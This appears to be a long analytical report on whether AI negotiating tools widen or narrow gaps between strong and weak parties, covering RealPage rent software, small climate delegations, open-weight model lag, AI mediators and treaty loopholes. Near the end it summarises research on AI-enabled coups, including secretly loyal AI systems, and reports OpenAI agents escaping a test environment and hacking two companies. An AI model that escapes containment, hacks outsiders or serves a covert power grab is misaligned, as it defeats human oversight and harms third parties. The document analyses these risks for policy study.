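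A supplier can paste an offer into an ordinary chatbot and ask for advice. Some agents also negotiate for sellers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* mentions FishBargain, which haggles for individuals on Xianyu, an online marketplace. Matching a large buyer's experience is harder, because the buyer can learn from thousands of suppliers' replies while each supplier sees only its own. Revilla and Saenz report that the system used by Maersk, a shipping company, got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier.

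### Landlords who shared their data

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to American landlords. This case differs because the landlords who used the software were competing with one another. Renters had nothing comparable to it. According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's products used confidential data from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts.

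The department alleged that the software also had rules that overrode its normal calculations and tended to raise rents. Landlords could reject a recommendation, but the lawsuit alleged that they had to give a business reason for each floor plan (Council of Economic Advisers, *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, 2024).

Suppose two similar blocks of flats stand on opposite sides of a street. If one landlord gets a better forecasting tool, that landlord can set rents more accurately, but a renter who finds them too high still has an outside option, which is to rent across the street. If both landlords take their rents from software that maximises their combined profit, the outside option becomes more expensive too. An excellent AI delegate would not help the renter much, because there would be no cheaper flat nearby to find.

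Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tried to separate the effect of better analysis from the effect of coordination. They matched data on which management companies had adopted pricing software between 2005 and 2019 with rents and occupancy in the 50 largest metropolitan areas. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords with the software charged lower rents than similar landlords without it, and filled more of their flats. In the recovery they charged more and filled fewer. So better analysis sometimes helped renters, because landlords who had it cut rents sooner when demand fell.

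Software that helps landlords coordinate should raise rents and lower occupancy as more landlords in an area adopt it, whereas software that only helps them respond to demand should move rents and occupancy in the same direction. Calder-Wang and Kim found higher rents and lower occupancy where more landlords used the same product, but no significant effect from neighbours who used a different one. Local differences in costs could also explain some of this, so they built a model of how renters in ten cities choose flats. The landlords' pricing was a better fit for a model in which users of the same software maximised their joint profit than for one in which each landlord maximised its own. Calder-Wang and Kim stress that this is not evidence of an illegal agreement.

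Estimates of the cost to renters vary a lot. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, estimated that in 2023 renters paid an extra $70 a month for each flat priced by the software, or 4 per cent of rent, and $3.8 billion in total. It assumed that landlords coordinated, and calculated how far rents would fall if they stopped. The administration was suing RealPage when the Council published this, but the Council used public data and worked independently of the lawsuit. The total leaves out rent increases by landlords who didn't use the software but raised rents because their competitors had, so the true cost could be higher.

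Calder-Wang and Kim's paper of February 2026 gives a much lower estimate of $25 a month per flat in 2019, across about 4.2 million flats. That comes to $1.26 billion a year, although the paper reports about $1.5 billion. Their conference slides, dated six days later, give $53 a month. The average rent in their ten cities was $1,431, so the two estimates are roughly 2 and 4 per cent of rent. The evidence therefore supports an increase of a few per cent at most, and its exact size depends heavily on the model.

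Some economists see good reason for the effect to be small. An article published by PYMNTS, drawing on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, argues that when buildings are almost full, a landlord has little room for renters who leave a more expensive competitor. Competition then does little to hold rents down, so landlords have little to gain from coordinating. Sharing information might also change rents without any collusion. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are developing a method to distinguish information sharing from collusion.

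No court has decided whether RealPage broke the law. RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025, and a North Carolina judge approved the settlement the following May without requiring the company to admit wrongdoing, WSOC-TV reported. With narrow exceptions, RealPage may no longer use competitors' confidential data when it calculates rents. It can still train its models on such data if the data are at least a year old and don't come from active leases. It may not obstruct landlords who want to reject a recommendation, and a monitor will check its compliance for three years.

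Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website, lists a fund of $359,925,000 for people who rented between October 2018 and November 2025. The defendants deny wrongdoing. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that the court approved the settlement in October 2026. The fund is less than a tenth of what the Council of Economic Advisers estimated renters had overpaid in 2023 alone.

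Under the settlement with the Justice Department, a landlord may still use software far better than anything its tenants have, provided that it calculates rents from the landlord's own records and public information. The department objected to competitors basing their prices on one another's confidential information. The same objection could apply to negotiating software if a vendor used what a supplier had conceded to one large buyer to help a competing buyer press for the same terms.

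### Two people and hundreds of documents

States have unequal negotiating capacity. Countries from the Global South often send only two people to the talks on a plastics treaty, according to GIZ, Germany's development agency. Those two may have to read documents that dozens of people read for other delegations. The annual UN climate conferences (COPs) have also become harder to follow. Between 2015 and 2024, the number of delegates rose from 30,372 to 54,148, broad agenda items increased by 21 per cent and official documents increased by 27 per cent, UN Today reports.

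These figures measure workload, not how much a country loses by sending only two people. A simple comparison of large and small delegations couldn't measure that loss, because countries that send many negotiators also tend to have large economies, aid budgets and more influence over other countries. A small country might get poor terms even with a hundred excellent lawyers. Governments were concerned enough about unequal resources in trade disputes to create the Advisory Centre on WTO Law, which gives poorer countries legal help, but that doesn't show how often better lawyers change the result.

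AI assistants could increase a small delegation's capacity without changing its country's wealth or power. GIZ's free and open NegotiateAI groups countries' submitted positions on the plastics treaty by theme. For COP30 in Brazil in November 2025, GIZ and three German ministries built a similar tool, NegotiateCOP, according to BMZ's *Small delegations, big impact*. Its designer, a data scientist with the German delegation, said the prototype could help countries such as El Salvador and Ivory Coast get through hundreds of official documents, PBS News reported in *Use of artificial intelligence both praised and criticized at COP30 climate talks*.

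Germany is also a party to these negotiations. A tool that selects which paragraphs matter to El Salvador could leave out something important, even if nobody intended it. African climate negotiators have an alternative from their own side. AGNES, an expert group that supports them, launched an assistant in 2024 that summarises UN decisions on agriculture and climate finance. AGNES's *ClimateAction-AI* also identifies risks and sources of leverage for African countries, suggests negotiating moves and drafts short statements for use in the room.

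Other assistants are for a wider public. The COP30 hosts offered a chatbot in more than 50 languages, and COP30's *Meet Macaozinho, an AI chatbot specialising in global climate change* recommends that delegations use it to track texts and find precedents. At COP29, a GainForest staff member held daily sessions teaching young negotiators from 14 countries to use an assistant called Polly, according to GainForest's *Supporting Youth Negotiators at COPs*. Most of these negotiators were not native English speakers, so help with reading and drafting may have been especially useful.

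The known trials of AI in negotiations are small, and the accounts of them describe convenience more than results. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) reports that negotiators from nine African countries used AI in Bonn in July 2025 to organise their priorities and find common ground, and that this helped them agree faster. Saving time is valuable to a delegation of two, but a group can agree on a common position quickly and still fail to get it into the final text. None of these accounts shows that using AI got a country better terms.

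### When can analysis overcome power?

When one side has a strong market position, the other may have little to gain from negotiating well. Suppose it costs a supplier $97 to make a shopping cart, and Walmart can buy an identical one elsewhere for $100. Even with a perfect AI delegate, the supplier could make no more than $3 a cart. Similarly, a government that relies on a neighbour for loans or military protection might understand every clause of a bad treaty and sign it anyway, because refusing would leave it worse off.

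Better models won noticeably better terms in the experiments, but these mostly gave the two sides a substantial surplus to divide and nobody else to deal with. The results are therefore more likely to apply to negotiations like the ore talks, where $30 million is at stake and neither state has a good alternative, than to Walmart's negotiations with a supplier it could easily replace.

Analysis can make more difference in climate talks because they cover so many issues and decisions normally need consensus. A small country can object to a harmful clause or trade its support for something it needs, but only if it notices the clause in time. A two-person delegation could therefore benefit more from software that finds such clauses than from software that bargains hard.

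Large delegations can use the same software, but they should gain less from help with reading because they already have people to read everything. They may gain more from tools that search for packages of concessions or estimate other governments' limits, which even a hundred people would struggle to do by hand. A small delegation could therefore catch up on the documents and still be at a disadvantage in the bargaining.

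## Will the gap close, or will an early lead grow?

If a delegation of two and a delegation of fifty both get a good AI assistant, the smaller one may catch up a little or fall further behind. The outcome depends on how much each gains from the same tool, and on whether the larger delegation can use this year's lead to build a bigger lead next year. Researchers have studied both questions mostly by looking at prices, benchmark scores and other kinds of work, rather than negotiation.

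### Why cheap tools should help the weaker side most

Incumbents already employ analysts, lawyers and negotiators, so software that does similar work mostly duplicates what they have. A large state, for example, could always hire human superforecasters for a first-rate forecast. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, this cost tens of thousands of dollars and took several weeks, so only a few institutions did it, for a few very important questions. A forecast of similar quality now costs a few dollars, which saves the large state some time and money and gives small states forecasts they could never afford before.

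Suppose we score the quality of each side's advice out of 100, with the large state starting at 80 and the small state at 20. Both adopt the same tool. The large state rises only to 95, because its staff already noticed most of what the tool detects, while the small state rises to 70. The gap falls from 60 points to 25.

For many purposes, the small state's 50-point gain is what matters. If it can now spot a clause that would bankrupt its mine, it is safe from that clause however good the other side's lawyers are. Similarly, in the supply-chain experiments, sellers with a strong model lost little when the buyer upgraded.

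When only rank counts, a 25-point gap in quality can still decide nearly every contest. Suppose a rich and a poor mining country compete for a ten-year contract, which goes entirely to whichever makes the better proposal. The quality of each proposal varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The poor country practically never wins when the gap is 60 points, and wins about 4 per cent of the time when it is 25, so improving its proposals by 50 points has gained it almost no contracts. The gap would have to shrink to about 10 points for it to win one contest in four.

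The result depends heavily on how much luck matters. If luck has a standard deviation of 30 points, the same tool raises the poor country's chance of winning from 8 to 28 per cent. Tenders, lawsuits and races to buy up scarce supplies are often contests of this kind, but the ore talks are not, because the small state gets something from any deal it signs.

### How fast do prices fall?

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) track the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That price fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

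An $8 forecast that got cheaper at that rate would cost about 62 cents after a year and 5 cents after two. But prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by 75-fold a year, and the pace slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance, until competitors reach it too. If so, the period when only rich customers can afford a given tool is short.

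Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work that found that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. Nobody has published a comparable series for negotiation. Getting a usable answer also requires data subscriptions and an official to check it, and there is no reason to expect their cost to fall 13-fold. In a comment below Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr added that investors cover AI companies' losses, so some of the fall in prices may come from a subsidy that could end.

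Lower prices don't change the ratio between two budgets. If one ministry can spend $1,000 on forecasts and another $100,000, the second can buy a hundred times as many at any price. But lower prices can help the poorer ministry catch up if the number of useful questions is limited. Suppose 500 questions about the ore contract are worth asking. At $8 each, the poorer ministry can ask 125 of them. A year later, at lower prices, it can ask all 500 for about $310, and the richer ministry gains nothing more by spending its remaining $99,690.

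That works only if one good answer per question is enough and spending more does not keep improving the answer. *The Price of Progress* also found that the best models have been getting more expensive to run, even as the price of any fixed score falls. Each year, a small state might therefore easily afford the previous year's best tool but not the current one.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

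Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are another route to equality. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 in June, but the maker of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it after release. How much these models narrow the gap depends on how old their abilities are by the time they become free to download.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Earlier flagship open-weight models were mostly two to six months behind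 at launch, with no obvious trend since 2024.

Other estimates of the lag are similar. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general ability. The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months in Barry's October comparison for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, and nobody has measured the lag for bargaining. Three to seven months seems a fair guess.

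Open-weight models are free to download, but the largest ones need expensive hardware and people who know how to use it. Sharp and colleagues therefore argue that open weights mostly shift the barrier from obtaining a model to running it. A ministry can rent the hardware, which need not be expensive. On security tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $6.12 per task for the open-weight GLM-5.2, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model of similar ability. Users willing to wait for newer capabilities can avoid renting by running a smaller model on a consumer graphics card. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on such a card a year or less behind the frontier.

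A constant lag can still mean a growing difference in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, and that open models are about 4.4 months behind. On these figures, when the best closed model can do 12-hour tasks, the best open one can do 7-hour tasks. If the lag stays the same, eleven months later they can do 48-hour and 28-hour tasks, and the difference has grown from 5 hours to 20.

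Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open AI, also estimates that the length of task open models can complete is doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But the trends probably will not hold that neatly, because Mozilla also says the gap resets with each cycle of new releases. It adds that either kind of model will do for tasks of under eight hours, which is more useful for a small ministry to know. Such tasks may already include reading a draft treaty for harmful clauses, but not planning two years of trade diplomacy.

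### Do weaker or stronger users gain more?

Access to the same model does not guarantee the same benefit. The best-known evidence that AI helps weaker workers more is *Generative AI at Work*, which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond published in 2025. They studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats. They compared workers who had the assistant with those still waiting for it, and found that it raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15 per cent on average. Less skilled and less experienced workers gained about 30 per cent, while the best workers got only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

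The assistant had learned from past chats, so it could pass on the best workers' habits to everyone else. A small delegation could in principle learn the habits of the best negotiators the same way. But the company owned its workers' chats. The foreign ministries and law firms with the most experienced negotiators do not share their records with rivals, so the tools available to everyone may contain less of what those negotiators know.

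An experiment in Kenya had nearly the opposite result. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly chose which of 640 small-business owners got an AI adviser running on GPT-4, a leading model at the time. They detected no average effect on the businesses. But owners who were already doing well did just over 15 per cent better with the adviser, and those doing badly did about 8 per cent worse. If one business earned $100 a week and another $50, these effects would change their earnings to about $115 and $46, widening the gap from $50 to $69.

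Otis and colleagues traced the difference to how owners used the advice. Strong and weak owners asked similar questions and received similar answers, but they chose different suggestions and carried them out differently. Struggling owners may be worse at telling which plausible ideas would badly hurt their business.

The two results are fairly consistent. A support worker handles one narrow problem at a time, can paste in the suggested reply, and soon sees whether the customer is satisfied. A shop owner has to choose a strategy and may not know for months if it was wrong. Negotiation includes both kinds of work. A small ministry will probably catch up faster in reading documents, checking figures and drafting than in deciding what to demand and when to walk away.

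Both studies also looked at people using AI for help. Sharp and colleagues doubt that the levelling effect will necessarily last when agents do whole jobs on their own. An AI delegate that chooses its own tactics might spare a weak negotiator the mistakes the Kenyan owners made. But a ministry might equally make those mistakes when it writes the delegate's instructions or decides whether to accept the deal.

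### Is there a ceiling on forecasting?

How far a leader can pull ahead depends on how much room there is for improvement. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who argue that AI will behave much like earlier technologies, think there is very little in forecasting. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes their argument that some events are so random that some error is unavoidable, and that skilled people are already close to that minimum. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

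The Brier score illustrates such a minimum. Suppose the leading candidate in a close election has a 70 per cent chance of winning, given everything public. A perfect forecaster, who says 70 per cent in every such case, will average a score of 0.21, and one who says 60 per cent will average 0.22. (The general formula is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², where p is the true probability and f the forecast.) The side with the better forecasts cannot get below 0.21 however much computing power it buys, so its lead here is only 0.01.

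The results for 2026 fit this prediction but don't confirm it. By summer, the best bots had matched Metaculus's professionals, who worked partly as a team. A ceiling would produce that result, but so would AI that happened to be passing the human level on its way to something much better. Scott Alexander, who wrote the article and usually disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan, could not find a decisive refutation. He expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and thought two years would settle it.

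The ceiling may be higher in finance, where Preseen's bot beat every human in a Metaculus tournament. But that result is little evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction, because they were predicting about events such as elections.

A ceiling would help the weaker side a lot. Once the leader can't improve any further, a follower six months behind needs only six months to catch up. But the minimum error depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a government has a secret source in the same elections. Half the time the source reveals that the candidate's true chance is 95 per cent, and the other half that it is 45 per cent. The government's average score is then about 0.15, which public analysis can't match. So if Kapoor and Narayanan are right, private information will matter more than model quality.

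The argument also covers only accuracy, not speed. An AI can produce ten thousand forecasts as accurate as a superforecaster's in the time a superforecaster needs for one, and a trade ministry could use them to compare thousands of possible contracts. PieArena found that leading models negotiate about as well as MBA students. This is consistent with a ceiling on persuasion, but MBA students are not the best human negotiators, so the finding does not establish one.

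### How a lead could feed itself

The simplest way for a lead to grow is for the leader to spend its profits on more of what produced the lead. Few others could match what the leading AI laboratories can already spend on computing. Epoch AI estimates on its *Our latest work* page that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Nearly all of it presumably goes on training models and serving customers. But if the company set aside one thousandth for its own negotiations, it would have about $40 million a year, enough for about five million forecasts at $8 each.

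Most of five million forecasts for a single contract would be worthless. Spending more on AI leads to better terms only if there is something left to improve. It might improve a search through the possible packages in a long contract, but probably not a forecast of next year's metal price.

Computing power is also unevenly spread between countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. All other countries share the remaining 18 per cent or so, unless they rent capacity abroad.

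The number of agents may come to matter more than how good each one is. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* for October, estimates that up to nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. Lower prices could give a ministry with six negotiators six hundred assistants, but they could also let its opponent have six hundred thousand. Whether the opponent benefits from the extra agents depends on how much useful work there is for them to do.

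Private data may be the hardest advantage to copy. Sharp and colleagues describe a loop in which a dominant firm uses its own data to build a better agent, the agent attracts more users, and the users generate more data. Walmart, for example, has used software to negotiate with thousands of suppliers. A competitor that downloads even an excellent open-weight model gets its general abilities, but no record of which suppliers gave way on payment dates and which walked out. The software will learn less from its ten-thousandth negotiation with a shopping-cart supplier than from its hundredth, so the loop should eventually slow, but nobody outside these firms knows when.

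### Terms that outlast the lead

Even a brief lead can do lasting damage. Suppose a better delegate on the other side costs the small state $3 million a year, which is roughly what the supply-chain simulations imply. If the small state renegotiates every year and gets an equally good delegate after six months, it loses $3 million once. If it signs a twenty-year contract before then, it loses $60 million.

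The small state could also refuse to sign until it has a better delegate. Suppose the unequal terms would give it $12 million a year and equal terms $15 million. Ignoring interest, signing now would bring in $240 million over twenty years. Waiting six months to sign on equal terms would bring in $292.5 million over the remaining nineteen and a half years. If the contract lasted only one year, waiting would leave the state worse off, with $7.5 million instead of $12 million.

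So the weaker party has good reason to wait when a contract is long, if it can afford six months without revenue, which poor countries often cannot. Waiting also doesn't help if the large state's delegate improves just as fast, so its value depends partly on whether there is a limit to how good these tools can get.

Rules can last longer than contracts. Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, argue that those who see what is coming can put resources, rules and defaults in place before others realise there is anything to decide. Suppose the large state's forecasters conclude that the metal will be scarce in three years. The large state proposes a trade rule that forbids limits on metal exports, and the small state, which expects no shortage, agrees in return for a minor concession. Three years later the small state has equally good forecasts but is still bound by the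 rule. Their paper is conceptual and offers no data on how often this happens. Governments trapped one another in bad treaties long before AI, and a state can withdraw from a treaty if it is willing to lose trust and trade.

Companies that run the systems where agents do business could have a similar advantage. Sharp and colleagues point to cloud providers, banks and large software platforms, which decide what outside agents may connect to and on what terms. A platform that sets those terms while its own agent is the best available could keep competing agents from the data they need, even after those agents become just as capable.

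### Which is likelier?

Copying and reinvestment happen at the same time, so the outcome depends on which is faster. In an invented example, a leader starts with a 25-point advantage. Each year, copying by rivals removes 60 per cent of the advantage, and reinvestment multiplies the rest by 1.5. The advantage falls to 15 points after one year and 9 after two. If copying removes only 20 per cent a year, the advantage grows to 30 points and then 36. A lead can therefore grow in one kind of tool while it shrinks in another, even if the same company owns both.

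Latecomers can quickly copy a leader when anyone can buy the tool and it works from public information. The clearest case is forecasting public events, where hobbyists matched the visible leaders within a season and the easy profits on Kalshi soon ran out. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that forecasting accuracy has a ceiling, reinvestment also adds little to a lead. The small state can therefore expect soon to be nearly as well informed as the large one about the metal's price next year.

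Rivals are slow to copy a tool that depends on secret sources or years of private dealings, or that its owner does not let anyone else use. An early lead seems most likely to grow in these cases, particularly in bargaining over many issues, where further searching can keep finding better packages of terms. A large retailer's knowledge of its suppliers has most of these features. A large state's knowledge of how far it can push a poorer government may have them too, although that kind of advantage is much older than AI, and it is not obvious how much AI adds to it.

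How much a lead harms the weaker side depends on what is negotiated while it lasts, as well as on how long it lasts. A 10-point lead that lasts for years may do little harm in yearly talks where there is plenty to share. But a lead of the same size that lasts only three months could do great harm if those months include a winner-take-all tender for a twenty-year concession.

### Seizing power instead of bargaining

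In the extreme case, the leader would not need to bargain at all. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (Forethought, 2025), examines this possibility. Anyone who wants to take over a country has always needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems could do these people's work, their refusal would no longer be an obstacle.

Exclusive access is one of the main dangers they describe. Once AI can do most AI research, the leading project might improve so quickly that a few months' lead became an enormous advantage in ability. The head of the company or government running it could restrict the best systems to a handful of people, perhaps for defensible security reasons. Those people could then use huge numbers of copies to work on strategy, hacking, weapons design and persuasion. The authors also worry about AI systems that someone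 has made loyal to a particular leader, openly or in secret, which could be dangerous even if many people had access to them.

Bargaining theory is of little use when one side can simply take what it wants. In the ore talks, the large state can only push the price so far because the small state can always leave its metal in the ground. An actor that can take the mine doesn't have to offer $81 million for its output. The concern in the paper is that an actor could reach that position by gaining a large enough lead once, without winning every contest.

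The argument depends on AI research speeding up sharply, on one project getting well ahead, and on nobody inside or outside that project being able to stop its leaders. Public evidence from 2026 is somewhat reassuring about the second condition. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first on Epoch AI's index in October, and that Google's Gemini was closer to the top than it had been since February. Open-weight models were only months behind. With several companies this close together, a group inside one of them would face rivals with comparable tools.

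But all of these comparisons use the date a company released each model. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A laboratory that stopped releasing its best systems would appear to be falling behind on the public charts, however capable those systems were.

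## Would unequal tools make agreements about AI less fair or less likely?

A laboratory that keeps its best systems private knows things about AI that nobody else in the negotiations can check. In the ore talks, the large state may have better tools, but both governments understand the metal they are discussing. In talks about AI itself, the laboratories and their host states make the tools, understand the technology best and would have to obey the rules. Smaller states and the public would also be affected by those rules.

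Suppose a leading state proposes a treaty under which small states promise not to host any training run above a certain amount of computing power. In return, the leading state's laboratories would keep to the same limit and sell the small states cheap access to their models.

### Refusing what you cannot check

The treaty is worth 10 to a small state if the limit restrains the laboratories. It is worth −20 if the laboratories have a training method that the limit does not cover, because the small state will have given up its own AI industry for nothing. The small state cannot tell which is true. If it thinks the probability that the limit works is p, signing is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is more than two-thirds.

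Suppose a small state lacks the tools to tell whether a proposed treaty is good for it, and would gain 10 from a good treaty but lose 20 from a bad one. If it puts the chance that the treaty is good at 60 per cent, it expects to lose 2 and refuses, even if the treaty is good. A more trusting state that puts the chance at 80 per cent expects to gain 4 and signs, but if it has judged the odds correctly, it still loses 20 one time in five. Unequal tools can therefore make agreements either less likely or less fair, depending largely on how suspicious the weaker party is.

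Independent advice can persuade the suspicious state to sign the good treaty. If the state starts out 60 per cent confident that the treaty is good, a favourable report from an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time raises its confidence to 86 per cent, and it signs. An adviser who is right 58 per cent of the time would be just good enough to persuade it. But a state that starts at 30 per cent needs an adviser who is right at least 83 per cent of the time.

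The leading state may gain by paying for this advice. Suppose the treaty is worth 12 to it and the advice costs 1. If the treaty is good and the other state would otherwise refuse to sign, paying for the advice secures its signature and leaves the leading state 11 better off. If the treaty is a trick, a reliable adviser will expose it and the money is wasted, so the offer to pay is somewhat reassuring. But the adviser has to be very reliable. If the adviser missed a fifth of all tricks, a cheating state would still gain on average by paying, because a 20 per cent chance of gaining 12 is worth 2.4, more than the advice costs.

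The leading state has no such reason to pay for advice to a trusting state, which would sign anyway, so free help is least likely to reach the parties most likely to accept a bad agreement.

Paid advisers may also favour whoever pays them. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the kind of access employees have. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks who would pay them. Karpf expects that the money to pay them as much as laboratory staff would come from funders who have invested heavily in Anthropic, and that evaluators earning a fifth as much would eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

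A biased adviser can still be useful to a party that is nearly persuaded. If the adviser approves every good treaty and some bad ones, its approval is enough to persuade the state that starts out 60 per cent sure a treaty is good, as long as it approves less than three-quarters of the bad ones. For the state that starts at 30 per cent, the limit is about 21 per cent. Bias therefore does the most damage where there is least trust, and rivals negotiating over AI have very little. The leading state could reduce the problem by paying for the adviser and letting the small state choose it.

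Before signing, a party also needs a way to check later whether the others are keeping their promises. Forethought describes an AI auditor that both sides jointly hire. It reads one side's confidential data, asks for anything that seems to be missing, answers a set of agreed questions and reports whether anyone seems to have tried to mislead it. The data are then deleted from its servers. A small state could learn whether a laboratory had respected the limit, without seeing the laboratory's secrets. Forethought thinks the really useful versions would be hard to build, because they would have to be extremely reliable even when the audited party was using AI to falsify its records.

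### Who owns the mediator?

Parties will tell a neutral AI mediator their secrets only if they trust whoever runs it. For a metals contract, they could rent a model from a company with no stake in the metals trade. Finding a neutral provider is harder in talks about AI, because the companies that make the best models are either taking part in the talks or subject to a government that is.

A small state would have reason to worry about a mediator hosted by its rival. The host might read what the small state had said in confidence, or tilt the proposals in the host's favor. In the ore talks, if the mediator proposed $93 million instead of $95 million, the small state would lose $2 million, and the price would still look like a reasonable compromise. The host's government could also cut off access in the middle of the talks, as Washington cut off foreign users of Fable 5 in June.

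A party with these worries might stay away, or take part but exaggerate its costs. The mediator would then find fewer deals, which would also hurt its owner. So a laboratory or leading state that wants an agreement has some reason to give up control of the mediator.

It could, for example, let a third party run an open-weight model on its own computers. Raschka estimates that the best of these models is about three months behind the best closed ones, which seems a small disadvantage if using it earns trust. But the best open-weight model is Chinese, and American officials might suspect that its maker had trained it to favour China. Forethought suggests transparent code and cryptographic protection for the most important talks, although the necessary security does not exist yet. A commenter on its article thought power would concentrate with whoever controls the systems that shape agreements,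 much as it does with the owners of financial infrastructure.

### Small groups move first

Small groups with clear interests often find it easier to recognise what they have in common and act on it. Five laboratories can hold every possible two-way conversation in ten meetings, while 190 states would need 17,955. In extreme cases, as Forethought notes, such coordination among small groups produces cartels and oligarchies.

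Suppose five laboratories could make a deal that gains each of them $200 million and costs each of 100 million customers $15. The customers would lose $1.5 billion in total, more than the $1 billion the laboratories would gain. Each laboratory would be willing to spend a few million dollars to arrange the deal, but few customers would give up an afternoon to save $15.

Better coordination tools could help the customers more than the laboratories, because the customers find it much harder to coordinate now. If an AI delegate could represent each customer for 50 cents, the total cost would be $50 million, a small sum compared with what the customers stand to lose. But a system that works for 100 million people still has to be funded and built. The facilitation system that Forethought sketches interviews between 3 and 300 people, maps where they agree and disagree, and revises its proposals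 until they have broad support. That is about the right size for the senior staff of five laboratories. Forethought expects coordination across whole societies to come later by default.

Secrecy makes the problem worse because a confidential mediator would let companies explore a price-fixing deal without revealing anything to outsiders. Forethought lists price-setting and coup plots among the possible abuses. But the same confidentiality would help rival laboratories discuss a dangerous capability honestly, so a ban on private mediators would also prevent some of the talks the public most needs.

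### Finding the loopholes

Forethought calls software that predicts how a set of rules will work in practice "charter tech". The software would turn a treaty or company charter into a map of who can decide what, by what majority, and who can appeal. It would check the map for known kinds of failure, such as one party controlling the agenda, and perhaps simulate actors trying to abuse the rules. It would then suggest safer wording.

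A list of weaknesses is equally useful to someone who wants to exploit them. The invented treaty limits each training run, so a laboratory might train several smaller models separately and then merge them. If the small state's diplomats learn of this loophole from their tool before the signing, they can ask for a limit on the total across runs, but if only the leading state's diplomats learn of it, they can keep quiet about it.

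When states search a draft agreement for loopholes, having a nearly equal tool gives a small state little protection. Suppose a draft has 20 loopholes, and the leading state's tool has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one while the small state's has an 80 per cent chance. If the tools' misses are unrelated, the leading state will find an average of 3.6 loopholes that the small state misses, and has a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one. Two governments using the same tool would mostly find the same loopholes, so a shared tool would protect the small state better than a slightly worse one of its own.

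Treaties also outlast the software used to check them, so even if both sides check the text equally well in 2026, whoever has the better tool in 2030 can search it again for loopholes. Forethought acknowledges that charter tech could help people capture companies or plan coups if few have access to it, but thinks the potential for misuse is low if everyone does. It suggests starting with online communities and open-source projects, which change their rules often enough to test the predictions.

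### The dispute over pacing AI in 2026

The main talks about AI in 2026 were about "pacing", or slowing development enough for safety work to keep up. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said development might have to slow to give society time to prepare.

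A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published a joint letter. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down, saying that every company and country was under intense pressure not to do so alone (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). They did not ask any company to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the effort and said it hoped to work with the government, other laboratories and open-source developers (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

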